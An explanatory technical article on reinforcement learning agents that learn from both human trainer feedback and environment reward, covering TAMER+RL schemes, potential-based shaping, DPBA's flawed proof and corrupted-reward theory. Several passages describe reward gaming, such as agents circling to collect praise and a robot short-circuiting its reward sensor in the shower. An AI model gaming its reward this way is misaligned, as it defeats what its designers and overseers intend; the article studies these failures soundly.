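# How agents that learn from both human trainers and environment reward cope with wrong, inconsistent or hostile feedback

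## Learning from a trainer and a task reward at once

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. The environment reward is a number that the designers compute from the task, such as points in a game, or minus one for every second a robot takes to reach a door. In some systems, a trainer also watches the agent and gives feedback by pressing a button for approval or disapproval, suggesting an action, or briefly taking over the controls. The trainer is a person or a program standing in for one. An agent that learns from both the trainer and the environment reward is a combined learner.

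Trainers make mistakes, get bored, change their minds and occasionally lie. An agent that learns from both a trainer and a task reward then has feedback that contradicts its own experience of the task. How it handles the conflict depends a good deal on where the feedback enters the learning algorithm.

### Reward, return and action values

Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. The return is the total reward from some point on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t so that distant rewards count for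 less. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard textbook.

A smaller version of the grid in Packt's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control* illustrates this. It has three rows of five squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right, and the three squares in between are a cliff. Every move earns −1, except that stepping onto the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The shortest route goes up one row, along the cliff edge and down again, which takes six moves and gives a return of −6. The route along the top row takes eight moves and gives a return of −8.

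Many algorithms learn action values. The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For example, suppose the agent is in the square above the leftmost piece of cliff and will take the shortest route after its next move. Moving right has a value of −4, since the goal is four moves away. Moving up has a value of −6 because of the detour. Stepping down has a value of −106, which is −100 for the fall and −6 for repeating the whole route.

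The agent begins with guesses for these numbers and corrects them after every step. Q-learning uses the rule

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state and α a step size. SARSA, the other common algorithm, replaces the maximum with Q(s′,a′), the value of the action a′ that the agent really takes next. The difference matters because agents explore. An agent that never tried an inferior-looking action would never find out that its guess was wrong, so designers often have it pick a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise (the ε-greedy rule). Suppose the agent steps right onto the square above the cliff, and its next move happens to be random and takes it over the edge. Q-learning adjusts the value of that step right towards −1 − 4 = −5, as though the blunder had not happened. SARSA adjusts it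 towards −1 − 106 = −107, and so tends to favour the top row for as long as the agent keeps exploring.

### Why add a trainer

Both algorithms are slow when reward is sparse or late. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, did much of the early work on adding a trainer. Their paper *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) uses chess to explain the difficulty. The usual formulation gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end of the game. An agent that blunders on move 12 gets no sign of the mistake until the game is over, and then has to work out which move was responsible. A competent spectator could have pointed out the mistake at once. Environment reward also reduces the amount of human data an agent needs, according to *CueLearner* (2025), a method for learning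 from a trainer's relative corrections.

Most of the combination schemes below grew out of TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which uses only the trainer's signal. Knox and Stone (2009) observe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a person who presses "good" or "bad" has usually already thought about where the action will lead, so the press resembles an action value more than a reward. TAMER treats each press as a label for what the agent has just done and fits a model H(s,a) to these labels by supervised learning. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest H, without adding up future approval.

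TAMER allows for trainers who react late or stop giving feedback. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so when steps pass quickly, TAMER spreads the credit for each press over several recent steps. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to climb out, steps came every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone credited each press to the steps between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before it. If the trainer presses nothing, TAMER makes no update, because the trainer may be inattentive or have left.

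Nine people trained Tetris agents with TAMER, and the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone's own SARSA agent cleared roughly 30 after hundreds of games. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, which did better than a well-tuned SARSA agent for about five episodes before SARSA caught up. The agents of the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind SARSA. A TAMER agent cannot correct for a bad trainer, because it treats whatever the trainer approves of as the right thing to do.

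### Four ways to merge the signals

Combining TAMER with reinforcement learning (TAMER+RL) gives the agent a second source of correction. Knox and Stone (2010) tried eight ways of combining them, and four worked reasonably well. Their 2012 paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, gave those four the names used below. In each, the influence weight β sets how strongly the trainer's feedback counts, and designers usually reduce it as learning continues.

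| Scheme | Rule | What the feedback changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βH(s,a) | The reward the agent learns from |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βH(s,a) | The choice of action and the value update |
| Action biasing | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βH(s,a), only while choosing | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1) take the action with the highest H; otherwise the agent's own choice | The choice of action |

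Suppose a nervous trainer dislikes the cliff edge. On the square above the cliff, H is −1 for moving right and +1 for moving up, while the agent has already learned the correct values of −4 and −6. Action biasing compares −4 − β with −6 + β, which are equal at β = 1. Above that, the agent takes the detour, which is two moves longer. Below it, the agent follows its learned values and moves right. If the trainer is instead malicious, with H at +1 for stepping off the cliff and −1 for everything else, the learned penalty is so large that action biasing makes the agent step off only if β exceeds 51. Under control sharing, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and with β = 0.3 the agent steps off at least three times in ten.

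The same value of β has different effects in different schemes. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone capped β at 100 for action biasing and at 2 for control sharing, where at any value of 1 or more the agent takes every action from the trainer's model.

Reward shaping and action biasing have similar formulas, and *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) shows how they are related. Under reward shaping, the agent learns from R + H, and its action values split into a sum of future environment reward and a sum of future approval, both with the same discount factor. Setting the discount factor for approval to zero reduces the approval sum to H(s,a), the approval for the present action alone, which gives action biasing. Under reward shaping, approval also affects the values of earlier states, so the agent can learn to seek future approval. If a trainer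 of the cliff agent gave H = +2 for every step along the top row, then with β = 1 each such step would bring a net +1, and the agent would do better pacing back and forth there forever than finishing.

Policy shaping, whose standard algorithm is Advise, instead treats feedback as evidence about which action is best. It multiplies the policy derived from that feedback by the agent's own policy. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this requires knowing in advance the trainer's consistency C, the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with the optimal policy.

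### How trainers fail

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) lists seven kinds of problem with trainers: accuracy, availability, concept drift (the trainer and the agent come to pursue different goals), a preference for praise or for criticism, preconceptions, knowledge and delay. It groups confusion, noise and malice under accuracy, but these call for different remedies, so for recovery it is more useful to sort failures by the pattern they leave in the feedback.

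- Independent random error. The trainer hits the wrong key or misjudges a move, with the same chance each time. Repetition cures it as long as C is above 0.5. With C = 0.7, the majority of 11 signals about one action is right about 92% of the time.
- Systematic error. The trainer makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, like the nervous trainer at the cliff. More feedback only makes the agent's model of the trainer more certain of the wrong thing. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same line when they separate the precision of feedback (low variance) from its freedom from bias.
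- Silence or tiring. The feedback likelihood L, the probability that the trainer says anything after an action, drops. Silence is hard to read: most of the Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further, which is neither approval nor neglect. Tired trainers can also become erratic. *GAINS* (2026), a method for learning from human operators who step in to correct an agent, attributes inconsistent corrections partly to fatigue and partly to fast control.
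- Changed criteria. The trainer was right by the old standard and is right by the new one, but the two sets of feedback conflict. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as the agent improves, though they had not tested it.
- Deliberate deception. The trainer wants the agent to fail. If C falls to 0.1 and stays there, the feedback is quite informative, since an agent that knew this could simply reverse it. A competent liar would therefore mix in some truth, or behave well until it mattered.

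Real trainers will often show several of these problems at once. Delay has no separate entry because a late signal is credited to the wrong action, and the resulting error can be random or systematic depending on how regular the task is.

"Error" in this list means disagreement with the optimal policy, which doesn't always make the advice bad. If the cliff agent explores at random one time in ten, it steps off the edge in roughly 7% of its trips along the short route. Each fall carries a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty is about 7 per trip, while the top row takes only two extra moves. The nervous trainer's advice therefore suits this agent while it is still exploring, even though it differs from the optimal policy.

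### Measuring the damage

One outcome to measure is graceful degradation, which means that as feedback gets worse, performance falls towards that of the same agent with no trainer, but not far below it. Knox and Stone set a stricter test for trainers who were trying to help, in which full success meant beating both SARSA alone and the TAMER-only agent, in total reward over the run and in performance at its end. With bad feedback, it is enough for the agent not to do much worse than it would without a trainer, but it makes sense to keep both measurements, since an agent can start very poorly and still finish well.

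In the 2010 experiments, SARSA alone did best when its initial guesses for Q were too high (optimistic), whereas nearly all the combined learners did best when the guesses were low. Knox and Stone therefore compared every combined learner with the stronger, optimistic version of SARSA. A damaged combined learner could have seemed to work well if they had compared it with the weaker version.

The other outcome is lock-in, where a trainer's mistake keeps controlling the agent's behaviour even though environment reward contradicts it. Lock-in is measured by recovery time, the number of episodes from when the bad feedback stops until the agent performs as well as it would have without a trainer. The mistake can lie in how the agent selects actions or in the values it learns. With action biasing and β fixed at 2, the cliff agent takes the detour whenever it isn't exploring, but its Q values are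 correct, so it recovers as soon as β drops below 1. With reward shaping, the mistake is in the values themselves, and the agent has to unlearn it step by step.

In a study by Knox and colleagues, two of the researchers trained Mountain Car agents for ten out of 500 episodes. Under reward shaping, the agents improved at first, but their performance collapsed within 50 episodes after training ended and took about 100 episodes to recover. Performance did not collapse under action biasing. Both trainers were experts, so the collapse reflects the reward shaping scheme rather than bad feedback.

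A few of the sessions are more relevant because they produced models H that, if followed alone, would have kept the car looping forever from certain starting positions. Agents that combined such a model with SARSA through action biasing averaged between −99 and −103 per episode, compared with −98 to −104 for agents with a sound model. This result is encouraging, but there were few such sessions and the flaw affected only some starting positions.

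### If the environment reward is wrong

Nearly all of this work assumes that the environment reward is correct. Knox and Stone call it "flawless by definition". The reward function and the transition rule together determine which policies are optimal, so the reward cannot be wrong about them. The trainer's consistency C, graceful degradation and lock-in all depend on this assumption.

That is harmless in Tetris, because the experimenters want a high score and the reward is the score. It is less safe elsewhere. Metz and colleagues observe that for many real problems, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem, and that a true one may not exist where the standard is a matter of taste. Suppose a household robot's reward counts only speed, and its owner disapproves when it shoves the chairs aside. Phasing out the owner's feedback would remove the only signal about the chairs,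 yet the definitions above would count this as recovering from the owner's systematic error.

A reward that is only noisy is easier to deal with. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses a vision model to judge whether a software agent has completed its task, and treats the verdict as a noisy yes-or-no reward. The paper builds on a 2020 result by Wang and colleagues, who showed that an estimate of how often the reward is corrupted is enough to construct a corrected reward that is right on average. If the observed reward r is 0 or 1, the corrected reward is (r − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁), where e₀ is the chance that the judge passes a failure and e₁ is the chance that it fails a success. With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.2, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, so real successes average 1 and real failures average 0. If the two error rates add up to 1,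 the denominator is zero and the verdicts carry no information, like a trainer's feedback at C = 0.5.

The correction requires estimated error rates that hold across the task. It doesn't help in the example of the robot and the chairs, where the reward function omits part of what the owner wants. In that case, the designer has to decide which signal defines success before anyone can say which is wrong.

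## What can be proved when the trainer is wrong

Most theorists decide at the outset to give the environment reward precedence over the trainer's feedback. They then try to prove policy invariance, which means that adding the feedback leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Such a proof covers the policy the agent eventually learns, however long learning takes. Bounds on regret also cover the learning period, because regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the optimal policy from the start.

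### A trainer who praises the wrong move

An example task has two states, A and B, and a goal. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can enter the goal, which ends the episode, or go back to A. Entering the goal gives a reward of 4, every other move gives −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At B, entering the goal is worth 4. Moving from A to B is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, so going back from B is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2.6 = 1.34. A trainer mistakenly praises going back, with H = 3, and gives no other feedback.

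Under action biasing, a Q-learning agent with correct values compares 4 with 1.34 + 3β, so it goes back whenever β exceeds 2.66/3, or about 0.887. Reward shaping has the same threshold, so the two schemes produce the same behaviour while the trainer is present.

The learned values differ, though. Under reward shaping with β = 1, going back earns −1 + 3 = 2 and returning to B earns −1, so circling forever is worth (2 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.79. The learned value of going back rises to that figure, and the value of moving from A to B rises from 2.6 to 4.21. Under action biasing, the value of going back stays at 1.34 as long as the agent sometimes tries the goal.

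Now the trainer leaves and β drops to zero. The action-biasing agent enters the goal the next time it isn't exploring. The reward-shaping agent still values going back at 5.79 and the goal at 4, and the higher value falls only when the agent goes back and gets no praise. With a step size of 0.1, the first unpraised trip lowers it from 5.79 to 5.49. The value of A falls too, which slightly speeds up the decline, and the eighth trip brings the value of going back to 3.95, just below the goal's 4. With a step size of 0.01, getting below 4 takes about eighty trips.

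### Praise that cancels out

One kind of extra reward can never change which policy is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and paid the agent for changes in potential:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof consists of adding up these payments along a path. Starting from s₀, the discounted total is

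[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the last state. That term disappears if the final state has potential zero, or if the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. The agent's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount whatever it does. In any state s, the value of every action falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same.

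Ordinary praise doesn't have this form. In the two-state example, the trainer gives 3 for going back and nothing for returning to B. The only potentials that produce those rewards are Φ(B) = −15.79 and Φ(A) = −14.21. Because the goal has potential zero, the trainer would also have to give an extra 15.79 for entering it from B. Going back would then be worth 17.13 and entering the goal 19.79, so the gap would still be 2.66. The gap closes because the trainer gives nothing for entering the goal.

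To give praise in potential-based form, a trainer would also have to penalize the agent for undoing a praised move, and by the right amount. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) recounts the standard example of what can go wrong without that penalty, a bicycle simulation from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded their agent for progress towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away again, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

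Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is that apart from rescaling the reward, any transformation without the potential form can make a suboptimal policy look best in some task. In a particular task, though, plenty of other praise is harmless, such as the mistaken trainer's praise at β = 0.5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies. A designer would need to know the task well to use this to screen praise in advance, and an agent that has to learn the task lacks that knowledge.

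Policy invariance does not limit how long a bad potential can slow the agent down. Suppose Φ(A) = 20 and Φ(B) = 0. Moving from B back to A then gives a bonus of 18, and returning to B gives a penalty of 20. An agent that starts with all its values at zero gets +17 the first time it goes back to A and +4 the first time it enters the goal, so it keeps going back until it has learned about the penalty. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list slower convergence and wasted exploration as the risks of a terrible potential, and describe the damage as limited because the optimal policy is unchanged. This is true in the long run, but few trainers or robots can continue for that long.

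### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People usually want to praise actions, but potentials over states can't single out an action. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended the method to potentials over state-action pairs, Φ(s,a). These shift the learned values by different amounts for different actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back when it chooses an action.

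The extension is awkward to use. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage one action and gives it a potential of 1 and everything else 0. When the agent takes the action, it moves from potential 1 to potential 0, so it receives an extra reward of −1 (ignoring discounting) and is penalized for doing what the expert wanted. To avoid this, the expert would also need to set potentials for whatever follows the action, which requires knowing how the environment works.

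Harutyunyan and colleagues solved this by having the agent learn the potentials itself. In dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), the expert supplies any reward function, such as +1 for every move to the right. The agent learns values Φ from the expert's reward with its sign reversed, and uses the latest estimates of Φ as the potentials for a shaping reward. At the same time, it learns values Q from the environment reward plus this shaping reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that once Φ settles, the shaping reward equals the expert's original reward on average. They also claimed policy invariance because the telescoping sum leaves only the initial potential Φ₀, so setting Φ₀ to zero would leave nothing to add back.

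One test of DPBA used a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and praise for every move right or down. An agent that simply added this praise to its reward got worse over time, because it learned to circle and collect praise. The DPBA agent learned faster than an agent without advice.

The two claims cannot both hold for arbitrary advice. If the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average, the agent is being shaped by plain praise, which Ng and colleagues had already shown can change the optimal policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in the proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020).

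The 2015 proof starts the sum of shaping rewards at the wrong time. When the agent reaches state s at time t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s,a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time. The proof used −Φ₀(s,a), which is correct only for the first state and action of the run. Starting Φ at zero therefore doesn't remove the term at later steps. To recover the optimal policy, the agent has to choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φₜ(s,a).

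The two-state example shows the size of the error. Suppose the agent always goes back and Φ has settled. The potential is −15.79 for going back, −14.21 for moving from A to B, and 0 for entering the goal. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−14.21) + 15.79 = 3 for going back and 0 for entering the goal. DPBA has converted the praise into potentials and then back into the same praise. The agent learns a value of 5.79 for going back and 4 for entering the goal, as under ordinary reward shaping. Adding the current potentials changes these values to −10 and 4, so the agent enters the goal. The −10 is the true discounted return from circling forever at −1 per step.

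It is less clear why DPBA escaped the praise loop in the 20 × 20 grid. The shaping reward equals the praise only once Φ has settled under a fixed policy, and Φ and the policy were probably both still changing over the 100 episodes.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the flaw in DPBA on a 2 × 2 grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of +1 at the goal, and an expert who gave +1 for moving away from it. An agent next to the goal can step away, collect the expert's +1, and still reach the goal two moves later. If the expert's reward is simply added to the environment's, this returns at least 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, compared with 1 for entering the goal immediately. Over 50 runs, DPBA did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more initial exploration, but the corrected version did.

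When an expert gave good advice by praising moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This happens because praise makes the potentials more and more negative as learning proceeds. The corrected agent adds the latest, most negative potential to a Q value that it learned from earlier, less negative ones, so the praised action looks worse than it should.

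Behboudian and colleagues' method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), therefore learns Q from the environment reward only and learns Φ separately. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s,a) − βΦ(s,a), and β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. PIES resembles action biasing, except that it adds future praise to the praise for the present action. In the 2 × 2 grid, it reached the optimal policy with the bad expert, and with the good one it learned faster than an unadvised agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, accepts both the flaw in DPBA and the guarantee for PIES under its stated conditions.

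The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers only convergence in the limit, which an agent can achieve whether it recovers at once or takes a thousand episodes. Once β reaches zero, a PIES agent is an ordinary SARSA agent with unusual starting values, and it converges if ordinary SARSA would. The same reasoning covers plain reward shaping with β cut to zero. In the two-state example, the agent using that method also reached the goal, but only after eight wasted trips.

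The experiments don't settle the question of speed either, because Behboudian and colleagues chose the length of the decay knowing how good the advice was. In the 2 × 2 grid, β took 5 episodes to reach zero with the bad expert and 50 with the good one. Someone with a real trainer would have to choose the length before knowing how good the advice was. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also objects that a fixed schedule wastes samples on bad advice and can drop good advice too early.

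### When only the choice of action is biased

Q-learning offers a stronger guarantee, which holds even if β never falls. Neither the reward nor the maximum in its update rule depends on why the agent took an action. A trainer who influences only the choice of action therefore affects which values the agent updates and how often, but not what those values move towards. If the task is small enough to store the values in a table, Q-learning finds the correct values as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns about the optimal policy while following a different one.

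This protects the values and leaves the behaviour exposed. With β fixed at 1, the two-state agent still goes back nearly every time.

Control sharing at β = 1 removes the protection, because the agent then takes every action from the trainer's model and never tries the goal. Its value for the goal therefore stays at the designer's initial guess. If that guess was 0, the value of going back ends up at −1.9, and the agent heads for the goal as soon as it regains control. If the guess was −20, the agent learns that circling has a value of −10, which is better than −20, so it keeps circling after the trainer has left. It can then escape only by exploring. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it tries the goal on about one visit to B in twenty. At a step size of 0.1, it needs six tries before the goal looks better than circling, which takes around 120 visits, compared with eight for the agent whose values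 the trainer had corrupted.

Low starting guesses are a realistic worry because nearly all of Knox and Stone's combined learners did best with them. Action biasing has the same problem if β is large and the agent doesn't explore.

Exploration can also be too weak to matter in practice, even when the convergence proof applies. Suppose a hostile trainer turns the agent back at every step of a ten-step corridor, and the agent gets through only by making ten exploratory moves in a row. If each move has a one in twenty chance, the agent gets through about once in 10 trillion attempts.

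SARSA loses the protection in a different way, because it is on-policy: it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including what the trainer makes it do. Suppose state A has a second exit that ends the episode and gives a reward of 0, and the trainer takes over only in B, sending the agent back nine times in ten. The true value of going from A to B is 2.6, and Q-learning would have had that value throughout, but SARSA learns about −1.45 and takes the exit instead. That is sensible while the trainer is around, just as SARSA's detour at the cliff is sensible while the agent explores. After the trainer leaves, the agent has to relearn the value of B from occasional exploratory visits, and needs about five of them at a step size of 0.1.

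Knox and Stone's TAMER+RL experiments used SARSA, which is on-policy, so the off-policy argument doesn't explain why action biasing did well there.

### When neither signal is known to be right

Everything so far relies on the environment reward being correct. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what an agent can do if the reward it observes may differ from the true reward in ways that depend on the state, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

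If there is no restriction on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every case. Compared with the best policy, any policy's worst-case loss of reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof pairs each possible world with another in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. For example, a policy that earns 0.9t in one earns 0.1t in the other. The robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false and its reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round.

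Agents can perform badly even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues constructed tasks in which the agent can reach and stay in any state and has many good states to choose from, while at most two states are corrupt. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still end up in a corrupt state permanently. So can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With ten states at risk of corruption, either agent can lose an average of 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1. This happens because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against an inflated reading.

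Learning is possible again if the agent can also get reports about a state from elsewhere. Suppose there are two states, and from each of them the agent receives a report on both. Both reports give a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If at most one state corrupts the reports that the agent receives there, then at least one report is sound, and since the two agree, both are right. More generally, Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones. In the second case a majority vote gives the right answer. (It stops doing so once corrupt reports can outnumber sound ones, which becomes important with hostile trainers.)

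A combined learner with a correct environment reward has enough information to find the optimal policy, however much the trainer lies. The mirror-image argument fails here because reversing the true reward would also reverse the environment reward that the agent observes. This result depends entirely on trusting the environment reward. In the case of the household robot and the chairs, the impossibility result applies in full to the owner's complaints.

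The result on reports from elsewhere fits faulty sensors better than people. It assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report is about. The nervous trainer at the cliff dislikes the edge wherever the agent is, so twenty reports about it from twenty squares would all contain the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

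Their bound on the learning time is also very large. For a task with 15 states and 4 actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other in 6 steps on average, the bound exceeds a trillion steps. They have the agent explore by a random walk to keep the proof simple, but a sensible exploration method would need far fewer steps.

### How much good advice can save

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, worked out how regret depends on the quality of the advice. They assumed that the environment reward is correct and that the agent starts with a complete table of predicted optimal action values. The table can come from any source, such as a simulator or an earlier task. The task has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the agent takes T steps in all.

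Without advice, regret grows roughly as √(SAT), ignoring factors of H and logarithms. Whether a table with few errors improves on this depends on which entries are wrong. Golowich and Moitra give an example with a single state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give slightly less, 1 − Δ. A table that predicts 1 − Δ for every action has only one wrong entry, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish the best action from the rest, and regret is still at least on the order of A/Δ. If the one wrong entry belongs to an inferior action, regret falls to about 1/Δ.

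The main condition, called distillation, follows from this. In every state, the table must not underestimate the optimal action. (In the full theorem, it must not greatly underestimate some nearly optimal action.) If the condition holds, regret grows roughly as √(|F|T), where F, the fooling set, contains the overestimates that could mislead the agent, mostly entries for inferior actions that the table rates at least as highly as the best one. If a task has 60 state-action pairs and F has 3 entries, this bound is about 22% of the corresponding bound without advice.

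Overrated and underrated actions have such different effects because the agent tends to do what the table recommends. It tries an overrated action, gets disappointing rewards and lowers its estimate. But it may never try an underrated action, in which case its estimate stays too low. If a trainer's feedback were used as the table, unfair criticism of the right action would therefore do more damage than misplaced praise for a wrong one. The nervous trainer makes this more damaging mistake by marking down the best move at the cliff edge.

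To protect against tables that fail the condition, Golowich and Moitra's algorithm sets aside part of the run for exploration. In the single-state version, the agent spends a fraction λ of its steps trying actions without regard to the table. After that it follows the table, but whenever a prediction falls outside the range that its own experience supports, it moves the prediction to the edge of that range. With several states, errors can build up from one step to the next, so the full algorithm decides separately for each state when to stop exploring. Still leaving out H and logarithms, the bounds are:

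| Advice | Regret grows at most as |
|---|---|
| Never underestimates the best action | √(λSAT) + √(\|F\|T) |
| Arbitrary | √(SAT/λ) |

Compared with λ = 1, setting λ = 0.01 reduces the √(SAT) part of the bound to a tenth when the advice is good, but can make the whole bound ten times as large when the advice is bad. Even with malicious advice, the average loss per step goes to zero, and the designer decides how much bad advice can raise the bound by choosing λ in advance. In another version of the theorem, the designer specifies the largest acceptable regret, within certain limits, and the algorithm calculates the remaining settings.

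The full regret bound for arbitrary advice is about √(SATH¹⁰/λ), so the guarantee weakens quickly as H grows. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T, and the bound is informative only when it is below T. For a grid of 15 squares with 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, that takes about 600 trillion steps even at λ = 1. Golowich and Moitra say that they did not try to keep the powers of H small, and the algorithm may well do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will within the few hundred episodes of a typical training study.

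A human trainer also doesn't provide anything like this table, whose predictions must cover every state, use the same units as the environment reward and stay fixed from the start. A trainer's button presses have no units and cover only the states the agent happens to visit, and the trainer's standard may change within a day.

Later theory has mostly moved to other kinds of advice. *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices* (2025) gives the agent a single fixed prediction of how the environment responds to actions. The paper claims to be the first to use predictions to improve learning in MDPs, although Golowich and Moitra had used predictions of action values four years earlier. Predicting transitions could be a more natural way to help for a trainer who knows how the environment works but not the best strategy, but the paper doesn't cover praise or criticism.

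*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) is closer to the problem of several fallible people, because the agent receives multiple comparison labels per episode from imperfect sources. More labels per episode reduce regret if the imperfection is small. If it is large, simply pooling all past labels can accumulate systematic bias and lead to linear regret, meaning the agent keeps losing about the same amount in every episode. The paper's algorithm aims to benefit from extra labels when the imperfection is small and avoid linear regret when it is large. This may not be possible in every setting. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that in repeated games against opponents who are also learning, no algorithm can always exploit accurate advice and also stay safe when the advice is inaccurate.

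An agent might instead ask for advice only when it is likely to be worth the price. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses such a rule, with a language model as the trainer. The agent estimates the value of asking, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result is at least the price. If the true value is always within the margin of the estimate, the agent never asks when asking isn't worth the price, and any net gain it misses by not asking is less than twice the margin. For example, suppose the estimate is 1.0, the margin 0.2 and the price 0.9. The agent doesn't ask, because 0.8 is less than 0.9. The true value could be as high as 1.2, so the agent could miss a net gain of up to 0.3.

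The comparison is with an ideal rule that accounts only for the present decision. The paper states that its theorem does not bound regret over the whole run, because an early answer can change what the agent learns afterwards. A related result, on advice that the agent can reuse in similar situations, assumes that when advice fails, the agent falls back on its own choice and loses only the penalty for asking. The agent can do that only if it can recognise failed advice, and a person who is confidently wrong gives it no sign that the advice is bad.

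## How fixed combination schemes fare with simulated bad feedback

Proofs about long-run behavior don't show how much harm a bad trainer does in the first few hundred episodes. Researchers usually measure this with simulated trainers, because they can set the error rate exactly and repeat a run hundreds of times. In the experiments below, the designer decides before learning starts how much the agent will trust the trainer, and the agent never revises that decision based on experience.

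### Guiding actions or changing values

Knox and Stone compared the four TAMER+RL schemes in 2012 on Mountain Car and on Cart Pole, where a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for each step it succeeds. They had people train TAMER models, then froze the models so that every scheme used the same feedback. The two Mountain Car models came from different trainers, and one of the researchers trained the Cart Pole model. All agents learned with SARSA, for 500 episodes on Mountain Car and 150 on Cart Pole.

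Knox and Stone's strict test requires a scheme to beat both SARSA alone and the trainer's model alone. At the best β for each scheme, action biasing and control sharing passed on both Mountain Car and Cart Pole. Q augmentation passed only on Cart Pole, where it earned significantly less reward than those two did. Reward shaping beat SARSA on Mountain Car but made no significant difference on Cart Pole.

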